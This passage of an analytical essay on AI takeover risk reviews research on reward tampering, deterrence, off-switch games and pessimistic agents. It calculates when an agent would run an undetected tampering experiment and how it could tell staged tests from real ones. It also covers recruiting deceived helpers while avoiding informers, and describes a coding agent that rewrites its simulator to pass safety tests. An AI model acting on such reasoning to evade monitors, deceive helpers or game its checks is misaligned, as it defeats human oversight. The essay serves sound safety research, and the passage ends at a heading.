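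An agent can also pursue a distant goal without predicting the distant future. It can gather money, access and computing power, which are useful however events turn out, and revise its plans as it goes. If an agent has a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent short contests, it will win more than half of them about 98% of the time, even though nobody can predict the result of the last contest at the start. Diminishing returns to foresight would therefore not protect people from an opponent with a small but lasting short-run advantage. People could protect themselves by having the same short-run abilities, which is the other part of Barak and Edelman's argument.

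### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman expect the agent's opponents to be people with powerful AI tools of their own. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the first would have much of an advantage. They argue that people would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and AI without such goals were far less useful in several key areas. They doubt the second condition. People may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system and use them for short tasks, and they can often check a solution that they could not have found. AI tools might also help people prove that important software is secure, which would rule out some of the plans a hostile agent could use.

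Narayanan and Kapoor develop a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people's power comes more from technology than from their brains. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They consider chess a misleading example because it rewards speed, which few real tasks do. When a task does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole.

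They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and they think people are already close to the best accuracy possible. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which matters more to whether an agent could recruit helpers. If they are right, controlling AI becomes far easier, and people could do it with ordinary engineering methods such as restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

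The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is true by construction, since it credits any improvement in AI to the people using it. The essay gives the example of chess, where the former world champion Garry Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that a person paired with a computer beat the strongest computers, although the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013. It also disputes the claim that AI's advantage comes from speed. People had reached about 40% accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. Both achievements took more than doing known work faster, and they showed that limits which had looked unavoidable applied only to people.

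These examples undermine the general claim about human limits more than the specific one about geopolitics, where chance plays a larger part. The LessWrong essay cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute projects that the models will match the best forecasters by mid-2027. That would still be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because forecasters who are all close to the limit set by chance should perform about equally well. AI would refute the prediction if it kept improving and clearly outperformed the best human teams.

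Even if people with AI tools can match a long-term planner, this helps only if they use the tools in time and the tools act on their behalf. Cohen's argument that other advanced agents would side with a takeover is about long-term planners, while Barak and Edelman have in mind systems whose goals end with the task.

### When people know the machine's strategy

Ismail, a political economist at King's College London, asks whether people could beat a superior machine if they could see how it would play. His theorem concerns two-player games in which both sides see every move. A person and a machine play each game repeatedly and swap roles, so neither benefits from having the better side. One outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher no matter how many times they repeat the contest.

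Ismail calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms the person in at least one game, the person outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average. He makes three assumptions about the person:

- *Freedom of the Mind*: the machine cannot copy the person's brain or otherwise use it to predict their choices.
- *Access*: the person can read and copy the machine's code, though not change it, and so knows its strategy throughout the game.
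- *Rationality*: the person chooses whatever brings them the highest payoff against that strategy.

Ismail concludes that no superhuman machine can exist if all three assumptions hold. For any machine, there is some game in which either the person will outperform it or experts will judge its play below average.

His proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns and can either stop the game or let it continue. In a simple ten-turn version, a player who stops at turn $t$ gets $t+1$ points and the other gets $t-1$. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10. At turn ten, the second player would get 11 points by stopping and 10 by continuing, so that player should stop. The first player can foresee this and should stop at turn nine, to get 10 points instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop at turn one,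 with 2 points for that player and none for the other. In experiments with long games of this kind, most people let the game continue for some time and earn much more.

The machine therefore has a dilemma. If it follows the textbook reasoning and stops at once, experts will judge its play below average. If it lets the game continue, the person can read its code and stop just before it does. For example, if the machine plans to stop at turn seven, the person stops at turn six and gets 7 points to the machine's 5. The machine can't prevent this because it can't predict the person.

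The dilemma is clear for a machine whose moves are fixed. Ismail holds that the person also comes out ahead of a machine that randomises, but this can fail with the payoffs above. Suppose the machine moves first, continues until turn seven, and then stops with a probability of 0.6 at turns seven and nine. A person who knows these probabilities, but not how the draws will turn out, does best to keep going until turn ten, which earns the person 7.28 points on average and the machine 8.64. A similar strategy puts the machine ahead when it moves second. To restore the person's advantage, Access would have to include how the machine's random draws will turn out.

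Ismail also considers what happens without each assumption. Without Access, the person has to guess the machine's strategy and may guess wrong, so a superhuman machine becomes possible again. An irrational person may play badly. If the machine can predict the person, the side that outguesses the other may win, which could depend on the machine's computing power. Ismail recommends strict regulation of digital copies of human brains and wide access to research on superhuman AI.

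Access is the hardest assumption to meet in a takeover, because an agent planning one has strong reason to hide its strategy. Developers have a complete copy of their system, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the system will do next year. Developers can also run the copy and watch it, but this reveals the agent's strategy only if the agent doesn't recognise the test. Rationality is also a demanding assumption. Anyone can download the code of a strong chess program, but hardly anybody can work out how to beat it. People have sometimes found weaknesses in strong programs, as the Go experiments described later show.

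The conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. In *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, the published version of the work, Ismail (2024) argues that an AI counts as general only if it is also superhuman in games without a clear winner or loser, such as the centipede game. That may be a sensible standard for generality, but an agent could do badly at the centipede game and still win a contest for control of its own reward. The theorem shows how valuable it would be to know an agent's plan, but it does not give people a way to discover that plan.

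### How an agent that falls short behaves

If Cohen is right that the threat of shutdown deters weaker agents from misbehaving, an agent that lacks the ability to take over is safe, at least for now. He thought it extremely unlikely that this ability would prove too hard to build. He said it might take another eighty years, but he didn't think that particularly likely.

This kind of safety depends on deterrence, which can disappear without warning. Suppose four successive versions of an agent have chances of 0.6, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.93 of succeeding at a takeover, and each needs a chance above 0.9 to attempt one. The fourth may attempt a takeover even after years of good behaviour from the first three, because that behaviour shows only that their odds were too low.

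Deterrence also works less reliably on a large population of agents than on one, because some will misjudge their chances. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 0.3 chance of success and estimate it independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Only about one agent in 740 would put its chance above 0.9, but the probability that at least one does so and makes an attempt is about 74%. That attempt would probably fail and alert people to the danger, but would have a 30% chance of succeeding. Copies of a single model would probably make similar mistakes, so either very few or a great many would make an attempt.

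People also have to be willing to switch a misbehaving agent off, which becomes more disruptive as they depend on it more. They can punish only the misbehavior they notice, and an agent far too weak for a takeover could still interfere with its reward in small ways that nobody sees, because this doesn't require great planning ability.

### When the objective itself is wrong

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also conclude that limited agents are safe and extremely capable ones are not, but for a different reason. In their model, the agent faithfully pursues the objective it is given, but that objective poorly describes what people want. Nobody interferes with any signal, unlike in the magic-box example.

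In the model, a true reward function $r^*$ scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1 according to the designers' real preferences. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy reward function $\hat r$. The designers might write the proxy as code or derive it from people's choices between pairs of examples. Both functions are "consequentialist", meaning they score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it.

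Marklund and colleagues measure the quality of the proxy by its mutual information with the true reward, $I(r^*;\hat r)$, which is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about what people want. If the designers convey their wishes in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. The first is untrained and moves at random. It falls over and lies there, doing little harm, so the world stays roughly as good as it was. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best result an agent can expect without any information about the world or people's wishes. The second robot is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making its camera images match some random pattern. It might rearrange the whole world to do so. The primordial value, $\bar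 V$, is the best result to expect from a highly capable agent whose goal has nothing to do with people's wishes, and Marklund and colleagues take it to be close to zero. They place a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

Their main theorem gives the information that a proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold:

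$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The second factor compares two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues an unrelated goal. The factor grows as arbitrary outcomes get worse, and roughly tracks the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The first factor is needed because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible to achieve. Marklund and colleagues define $p_{\text{att}}$ as a capable agent's highest chance of achieving any single outcome. If it is one in a million, the designers need something like a list of a million safe outcomes for the agent to find one it can achieve.

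The size of this bound depends on numbers that nobody knows. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for the second coin and an attainability of one in a billion, it is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, because they suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the designers would need millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing a particular one in full, especially if many outcomes are safe. The theorem gives the form of the bound, but the claim that the bound is impossibly large rests on these informal estimates.

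The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about the others. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since anyone who knows that a small famine is bad can infer that a larger one is worse. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and illustrate this with an extreme case in which either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. At the opposite extreme, a group might contain a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the first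 factor falls from a million to about 1.6. So the result depends heavily on how outcomes resemble each other.

In their example of a catastrophe, this route comes close to reward intervention. A coding agent manages software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent relaxes the limits, so the number of outages falls, and it rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The risk of a huge blackout rises. Rewriting the simulator intervenes in the provision of reward, but relaxing the limits does not, because the count of outages remains accurate. Securing the reward channel would therefore not remove the danger. A perfect measure of what people want would remove it in this model, though not in Cohen's.

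The two routes also give different reasons why weaker agents are safe. Cohen's argument relies on deterrence, while in this model an agent is safe, whether or not anyone is watching, as long as it is not competent enough to reach the extreme outcomes where proxy and true reward diverge. But the model treats people who fight back as part of the environment, as the theorems on power-seeking do. The fully capable agent knows that environment when it chooses its plan, so the model assumes from the start that the agent can outplan people.

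Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on ability can improve the outcome as well as avert catastrophe, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best that can be done with no information, and let the agent move away from it only as far as the gain in proxy reward justifies a penalty for the distance. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. However few bits the designers can convey, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected result better than $V_0$. The proof uses a proxy made up of a small component of the true reward plus random noise. A small step in the direction this proxy favours helps on average, even though optimising it to the extreme could be disastrous.

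The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and limit exist. It provides no way to find them, and the improvement could be tiny. Developers already use rough versions of such limits when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop its training early. But a limit that makes an agent safe also reduces what the agent can achieve, and Barak and Edelman's competing companies would both be tempted to loosen it.

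Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorem does not cover this case because it assumes an objective fixed in advance. People could then correct the proxy as soon as they saw the grid's safety limits change. But a sufficiently capable agent might have a reason to interfere with those corrections too.

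## If experiments are costly or get noticed

Ordinary experience fits the proximal and distal models equally well, and guessing between them is too risky for the agent. If it gives the proximal model a probability of 0.01, intervening straight away means risking the good reward it already receives on a hypothesis it considers 99% likely to be false. The argument therefore depends on the agent running a test, which people might notice.

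An accident could give the agent evidence without an experiment. Suppose a smudge on the lens makes a 1 look like a 7, so that the box shows 0.61 and the agent receives 0.67. The proximal model predicts this and the distal model doesn't, so the agent has learned something without doing anything that people could punish. One fault isn't conclusive, because "reward is the number on the box, with occasional errors" also fits. But only the proximal model predicts which errors will occur. Designers who hope to deter experiments would also have to keep their equipment nearly free of such faults.

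### The price of being caught

Adding the risk of detection to the earlier condition for testing gives

$$w \cdot g \cdot T > c + q \cdot L$$

As before, $g$ is the gain per step if the proximal model is true, and $c$ is the reward the agent gives up by testing. The weight on the proximal model is now $w$, and the number of steps left is now $T$. The symbol $q$ now stands for the chance that people notice and respond, and $L$ is the reward the agent loses if they do.

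With $w = 0.01$, $g = 0.1$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the left side is 1,000. The agent earns 0.9 per step by complying, so it loses $L = 900{,}000$ if people switch it off for experimenting. The experiment is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 999/900,000, or about 0.11%. An overseer who would catch one such experiment in 500 is enough to make its expected value negative.

That is a low threshold for the overseer to meet, even though somebody has to see the experiment, recognise it as tampering and act on it. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 10% and 20%, then $q$ is 1%, about nine times the level at which this agent gives up. But $q$ is the agent's own estimate, so an agent that sufficiently underestimates how watchful people are will still run the test.

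With $T = 5$, the left side is 0.005 and the cost alone is 1, so the test never pays, even if nobody is watching. A longer horizon helps the agent only up to a point:

| Steps left | Expected gain from testing | Reward at stake | Test pays if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 4.5 | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 1 | 900 | Never pays |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900,000 | 0.11% |
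| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000,000 | 0.11% |

Dividing the inequality by $T$ explains the pattern. If $\ell$ is the loss per remaining step, so that $L = \ell T$, the condition becomes

$$w \cdot g > \frac{c}{T} + q \cdot \ell$$

The fixed cost $c/T$ shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. The penalty $q \cdot \ell$ stays the same size, because an agent with more future reward to gain also has more to lose. Cohen's fourth assumption, that a brilliant agent can find a low-cost experiment, concerns $c$ and doesn't reduce $q \cdot \ell$, which is the only term that matters for an agent with a long horizon.

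The ceiling on $q$ is therefore about $wg/\ell$, which depends on the agent's beliefs and on how people treat it. An agent that considers the two models equally likely will accept a 5.6% chance of detection. A poorly rewarded agent, receiving 0.5 per step, has more to gain and less to lose, so it will accept 1% even with $w = 0.01$. If people retrain a caught agent so that it still receives 0.6, the well-rewarded agent's ceiling rises from 0.11% to 0.33%. If the reward is noisy, the agent may have to repeat its test, which increases the total risk. Twenty tests with a 0.01% risk each add up to about 0.2%, which exceeds the 0.11% ceiling.

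The gain $g$ also depends on whether the agent's later intervention would succeed, and setting $g = 0.1$ assumes that it certainly would. If a takeover succeeds with probability $p$ and failure brings nothing, then $g = p - 0.9$ when $p$ is above 0.9, and zero otherwise, so the test is worth nothing unless $p$ is above 0.9. At $p = 0.95$, the ceiling on $q$ falls to about 0.06%.

An agent too weak to take over today may still value what an experiment would reveal, because that value depends on the best chance it expects to have later. But it has little reason to run the experiment early. It can wait until it is nearly ready to use the result, unless it expects testing to become harder. A calculating agent is therefore likely to run few early experiments, which would give people few chances to notice a warning.

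An agent could also avoid the penalty for experimenting by taking power first. Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power just to make sure that things go well. Once in control, it could compare the two models with nobody left to punish it. Human monitoring deters an agent that wants power only because of what a test might reveal, but this agent wants power for another reason.

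### Alert people who miss the experiment

Cohen's argument assumes that people notice what the agent is doing at one point and miss it at another. He assumes they notice when he explains why the agent would take over instead of cheating quietly. One host of the podcast Hear This Idea suggested that an agent able to build a defence against comets could surely alter its own code. Cohen replied that if the agent thinks its reward is the number the camera sees, altering its code would not raise that number. An agent already sure of nearly full reward would also be wary of breaking into the computer it runs on, in case something went wrong. The other host compared this to performing brain surgery on oneself.

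The first host was not persuaded, because changing a line of code takes far less skill than conquering the world. Cohen then returned to his point that people would shut the agent down once they noticed the hack. He gave a different answer to the idea that the agent might erase its memory of low rewards. He said that no model that fits the agent's experience predicts more reward from forgetting.

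For the argument to work, people must be alert enough to punish a small, visible hack. They must also miss the experiment that led the agent to want one, because if they would catch it, the experiment would not be worthwhile and the agent would not run it. But if they would overlook the hack as well, a quiet hack is enough and the agent hardly needs to take over.

Both requirements can hold at once, because a test is brief and a hack has to last. Suppose people have a one in 100,000 chance per step of noticing any interference. A one-step test then carries a 0.001% risk, far below the agent's ceiling. A hack meant to last the rest of the horizon would survive 100,000 steps on average and earn about 100,000, while complying would earn 900,000. With the numbers used here, running the test is worthwhile even though the hack is not, as long as the chance of detection is between roughly one in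 five million and one in 900 per step.

Lasting records remove that range. If the equipment stores every image and every reward, people can find the trace of a one-step test for as long as they could find a hack. If they are as likely to find that trace at each step as they are to notice a hack, the test is worth running only when that chance is below about two in a billion per step, and people that inattentive would let a standing hack run too. This assumes that the agent keeps complying after the test, as it expects to do in 99 cases out of 100, that somebody reads the records, and that the agent can't change them.

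Careless monitoring also makes takeover less attractive to the agent. If people had only a 1% chance of ever discovering a hack, the agent could earn about 0.995 per step by cheating quietly, so a takeover would be worth attempting only if its probability of success were above 0.995. Cohen would say that a sufficiently advanced agent has better odds than that. An agent with worse odds would do better to keep cheating quietly, which would make it useless to people but not hostile.

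### Agents with little reason to test

A chess program doesn't meet the condition. If the proximal model starts with a billionth of the weight, as in the earlier calculation, then $w \cdot g \cdot T$ is only 0.0001 over a million steps. The program would need a horizon of more than ten billion steps before an undetectable test was worth one unit of reward. It also has only about twenty moves to choose from at each turn, while an agent acting in the world can search a vast number of actions for an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

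A strong bias protects people only if it favours the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the world. Cohen describes an assistant that is certain its reward consists of hearing a person say that its work was perfect. Because the assistant is certain, it skips the experiment. But it hears through a microphone, and it would still interfere with what the microphone picks up. This bias sets $w$ close to 1 in the inequality.

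Cohen also expects the right bias to be hard to keep in a versatile agent. He discusses a game in which the star is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. An agent that became certain its goal was to go right would fail once the star appeared on the left, but one that had kept open the possibility that its goal was to reach the star would soon adapt. Developers who want agents that cope with new situations will therefore tend to select open-minded ones, and these might also consider hypotheses about the camera.

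Myopia works through $T$, but only if people measure the horizon correctly. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent doing much harm if it cares only about the next hour. But if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, it would need only enough time to do that, which may be much less than a takeover requires. The next section covers his boxed agent, which combines a short horizon with physical isolation.

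### Agents that assume the worst

The pessimistic agent is the most thoroughly worked-out exception. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define it by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they account for more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the plan

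$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the reward that world-model $\nu$ predicts for plan $\pi$, and $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has kept. Under the formula, the agent picks the plan whose lowest predicted reward across these models is highest.

In the running example, the agent gives up 1 unit of reward to run the test, and gains 100,000 if the proximal model is true or nothing if the distal model is true. An ordinary agent takes the weighted average and values the test at 999. A pessimistic agent that has kept both models values it at −1, however long its horizon. It refuses the test even when nobody is watching, because its calculation doesn't involve $q$. Cohen and Hutter make this point in an informal appendix. They say they have not settled the matter, and that reassuring arguments deserve more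 scrutiny than worrying ones.

One weakness is that the protection lasts only while the distal model stays in the set. The smudged lens could drive it out. For such cases, Cohen and Hutter have a theorem about unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened and that a program with limited computing time could recognise from the agent's history and next action. The designers don't need to know how to describe it. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

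$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the true world-model, $w(\mu)$ its initial weight, and $c_E$ the relative weight of a rival model built from $E$.

This rival model matches the true model until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models predict the agent's experience equally well, so the rival's weight relative to the true model stays the same. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the rival in the set, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. A takeover is an unprecedented event, and so is putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera if nobody has done it before.

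The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it has learned so much that $w(\mu)$ is nearly 1, and that describing $E$ takes twenty extra bits, which makes $c_E$ about one millionth. To be 99% sure of avoiding $E$, the designers need to set $\beta$ to about 0.99999999, which makes the agent so cautious that it takes a great many strange hypotheses seriously.

The agent can still function because its mentor sometimes acts in its place. It defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when that worst case is zero whatever the agent does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero. It may also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a coin, the agent learns to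 choose heads more than half the time.

The guarantee doesn't cover anything the mentor does, and no computer could run the full agent with a rich set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he was stuck trying to build a practical version of the agent. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter and others in which one neural network is trained to maximise reward while another, which models the environment, is trained to minimise it without contradicting past data. Cohen found it plausible that a scaled-up version could be safe and better than people.

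Later theory explains why such agents need a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a world with two untried actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, both permanent. An agent can't look for heaven without risking hell, so no learning method can promise a good result without extra assumptions or outside help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that have no mentor but can decline to act, for a safe reward of zero. This caution works if most situations resemble familiar ones, but if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't safely find out where acting would earn more than zero.

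*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI that leaves all exploration to its mentors. It consults a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. Its total shortfall against the best mentor after $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average shortfall per step falls about tenfold when $T$ grows a thousandfold. It also never takes a simple unsafe action that its mentors would never take. If developers could build agents like this at a reasonable cost, Cohen's argument could not assume that those agents would run the experiment. It could still assume this of ordinary agents, which developers might prefer because they are bolder.

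### When people run the experiment

People could also experiment on the agent. Cohen and colleagues based the ban they proposed in *Science* in 2024 on the claim that such tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable long-term planner. To test whether an agent would escape, people could give it a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a staged one, which is uninformative if the agent recognises it. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, describes the same dilemma and notes that people, too, behave differently in job interviews.

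Suppose a well-rewarded agent has a takeover threshold of 0.9, meaning it acts only if its overall chance of success is higher than that. It sees an opportunity that would succeed with probability 0.98 if real, but would get the agent switched off if staged. The agent holds back if it thinks the chance of a trap is more than about 8%, so staged tests expose only agents that think a trap is very unlikely.

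Tests can still deter an agent even if they reveal nothing. If one tempting opportunity in ten is staged and the agent can't tell which, it will pass up the real ones as well. Cohen's objection applies only to an agent that can tell, so the usefulness of testing depends on how well the agent can distinguish a test from real use. A more capable agent will presumably be better at this. The section on incidents covers agents that probed their own evaluation.

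Cohen and colleagues also note that withholding reward from a capable agent gives it a strong incentive to take people out of the loop. A large $L$ therefore makes people safer while the agent's chance of a successful takeover is low, because it deters the agent from experimenting, but it also gives the agent more reason to plan for a time when that chance is high.

### Proof in place of testing

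If tests are unreliable, inspecting an agent's program cannot always replace them. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no general method can determine whether a program is safe. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They then imagine a machine that runs a harmless, isolated program, followed by a routine that harms people. The machine does harm exactly when the isolated program stops, so a perfect harm-checker could decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain one.

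The theorem is sound, but it concerns a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. People could settle for a gatekeeper that blocks everything it can't prove harmless. This would be safe, though it would also block many useful programs.

One of their examples has since shown that particular cases can be solved even when the general problem cannot. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify one. In 2016, about forty machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration resolved the remaining cases and proved that any five-state machine that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps.

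Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so it always stops, and in principle one could check its answer to every possible input. But there are too many inputs to check. An input of 300 bits has $2^{300}$ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that replaces any answer a judging program rejects. Somebody still has to write the judging program, and a plan spread across many harmless-looking answers could pass it.

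Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this approach covers only one fixed system at a time. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system certified as safe will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This result also concerns arbitrary systems, so developers could still require every modification to come with a proof that a simple program can check. He accepts that such measures exist but considers them a sacrifice, because they limit what the system can become.

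These theorems matter less for reward intervention than their titles suggest, because they only rule out a checker that would catch every possible agent. The agent in the running example gives up its experiment once the chance of detection passes 0.11%, and computability theory does not prevent people from detecting it that often. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety, though they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

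### When the agent knows more than its overseers

In the cases so far, people who see an agent avoid their control have good reason to suspect it. Work on off-switch games complicates this. In the original 2017 game, an assistant and a person receive the same payoff, and the assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the assistant is unsure what the person wants, and the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, waiting is always at least as good for the assistant as its other options.

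Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code brings both sides these payoffs:

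| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code and does best to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older type of code without asking and waits only with the newer type, they avoid the crash, which has a payoff of -5, and the average rises to 1.75. The assistant then bypasses the off switch some of the time, even though it and the person have the same payoffs.

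Giving the person more information doesn't always fix this, and it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the person knows the full number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the payoff if both sides play as well as possible. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the payoff.

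The results change if the person ignores what the assistant's choice to wait reveals. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant acting in the person's interests may prefer to keep them less informed.

These games have a single round, and asking the person carries no penalty. The assistant also shares the person's payoff, which a reward-intervening agent does not, so the results don't predict how such an agent would behave. They are still relevant to $q$, because if well-meaning assistants sometimes act without asking, overseers can't treat every bypassed off switch as tampering, and an agent running an experiment becomes harder to pick out.

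## If helpers cannot be recruited

An agent that can only display text cannot by itself put a sheet of paper in front of a camera or defend the camera against comets. It needs a person to act physically for it, or a program with access to machines. Such helpers give it the rich set of actions described in Cohen's fifth assumption. A helper may be a person who knows about the plan, a person who doesn't, or a program that the agent starts.

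### People who do not know the plan

An unwitting helper carries out a task that looks ordinary, such as replacing a cable, renting a server or approving an invoice. The agent must be able to reach people and give them a reason to do the task, usually money or an employer's authority. It must also split the plan into pieces that look harmless, and ensure that nobody sees enough of them together to recognise what they are for.

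People can remove these conditions. An agent without a bank account can't hire anyone, and a supplier can ask who is buying and why. A company can route all of an agent's requests through one office, whose staff may notice a pattern that no single recipient could see. Such checks become harder once agents routinely place orders for their owners, because a suspicious request then looks like an ordinary one.

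Keeping helpers ignorant of the plan protects the secret but makes their work less reliable. A technician who doesn't know what the cable is for can't tell a harmless shortcut from one that ruins the plan, and the agent can't explain the difference without revealing the plan.

### People who know the plan

A willing helper can improvise, lie to colleagues and take steps that no innocent request would explain. The agent has to pay, threaten or persuade this person and make believable promises, which is difficult if it plans a takeover. On Cohen's account, an agent in control uses all the energy it can get to protect its reward, so it would have no reason to pay its helpers afterwards or even leave them food. Anyone who understood this would refuse to help, unless they wanted that outcome. So the agent will usually have to deceive its willing helpers about its purpose, and any who find out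 may turn against it. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that an AI that acts by showing people text loses most of its power if they come to trust an opposing AI instead.

Each informed helper is also a possible informer. Suppose that 100 people know the plan and each has a 1% probability of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

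| Informed helpers | Nobody reports, at 1% each | Nobody reports, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The well-rewarded agent in the earlier example attempts a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.9. If each informed helper has a 1% chance of reporting the plan, and one report is enough to stop it, this agent can involve at most ten of them, even if nothing else can go wrong. The poorly rewarded agent, with a threshold of 0.5, can involve at most 68. A thousand unwitting helpers, each with a 0.01% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, are about as risky as ten informed ones.

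Time and refusals make secrecy harder. If ten helpers each have a 1% chance of reporting the plan each year, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is again 37%. People who refuse can also talk. Suppose one person in five agrees and one refuser in ten reports the approach. The agent will meet about 40 refusals while recruiting ten helpers, and the chance that none of them leads to a report is only 1.5%.

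Other factors favour the agent. Members of a close-knit group may all stay silent together, so assuming that they act independently can exaggerate the risk of exposure. Reports matter only if somebody believes them. If people act on one report in five, the plan with 100 helpers has an 82% chance of escaping exposure instead of 37%. Protection for informants and a trusted place to report therefore make people more likely to speak and more likely to be believed.

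### Programs that the agent starts

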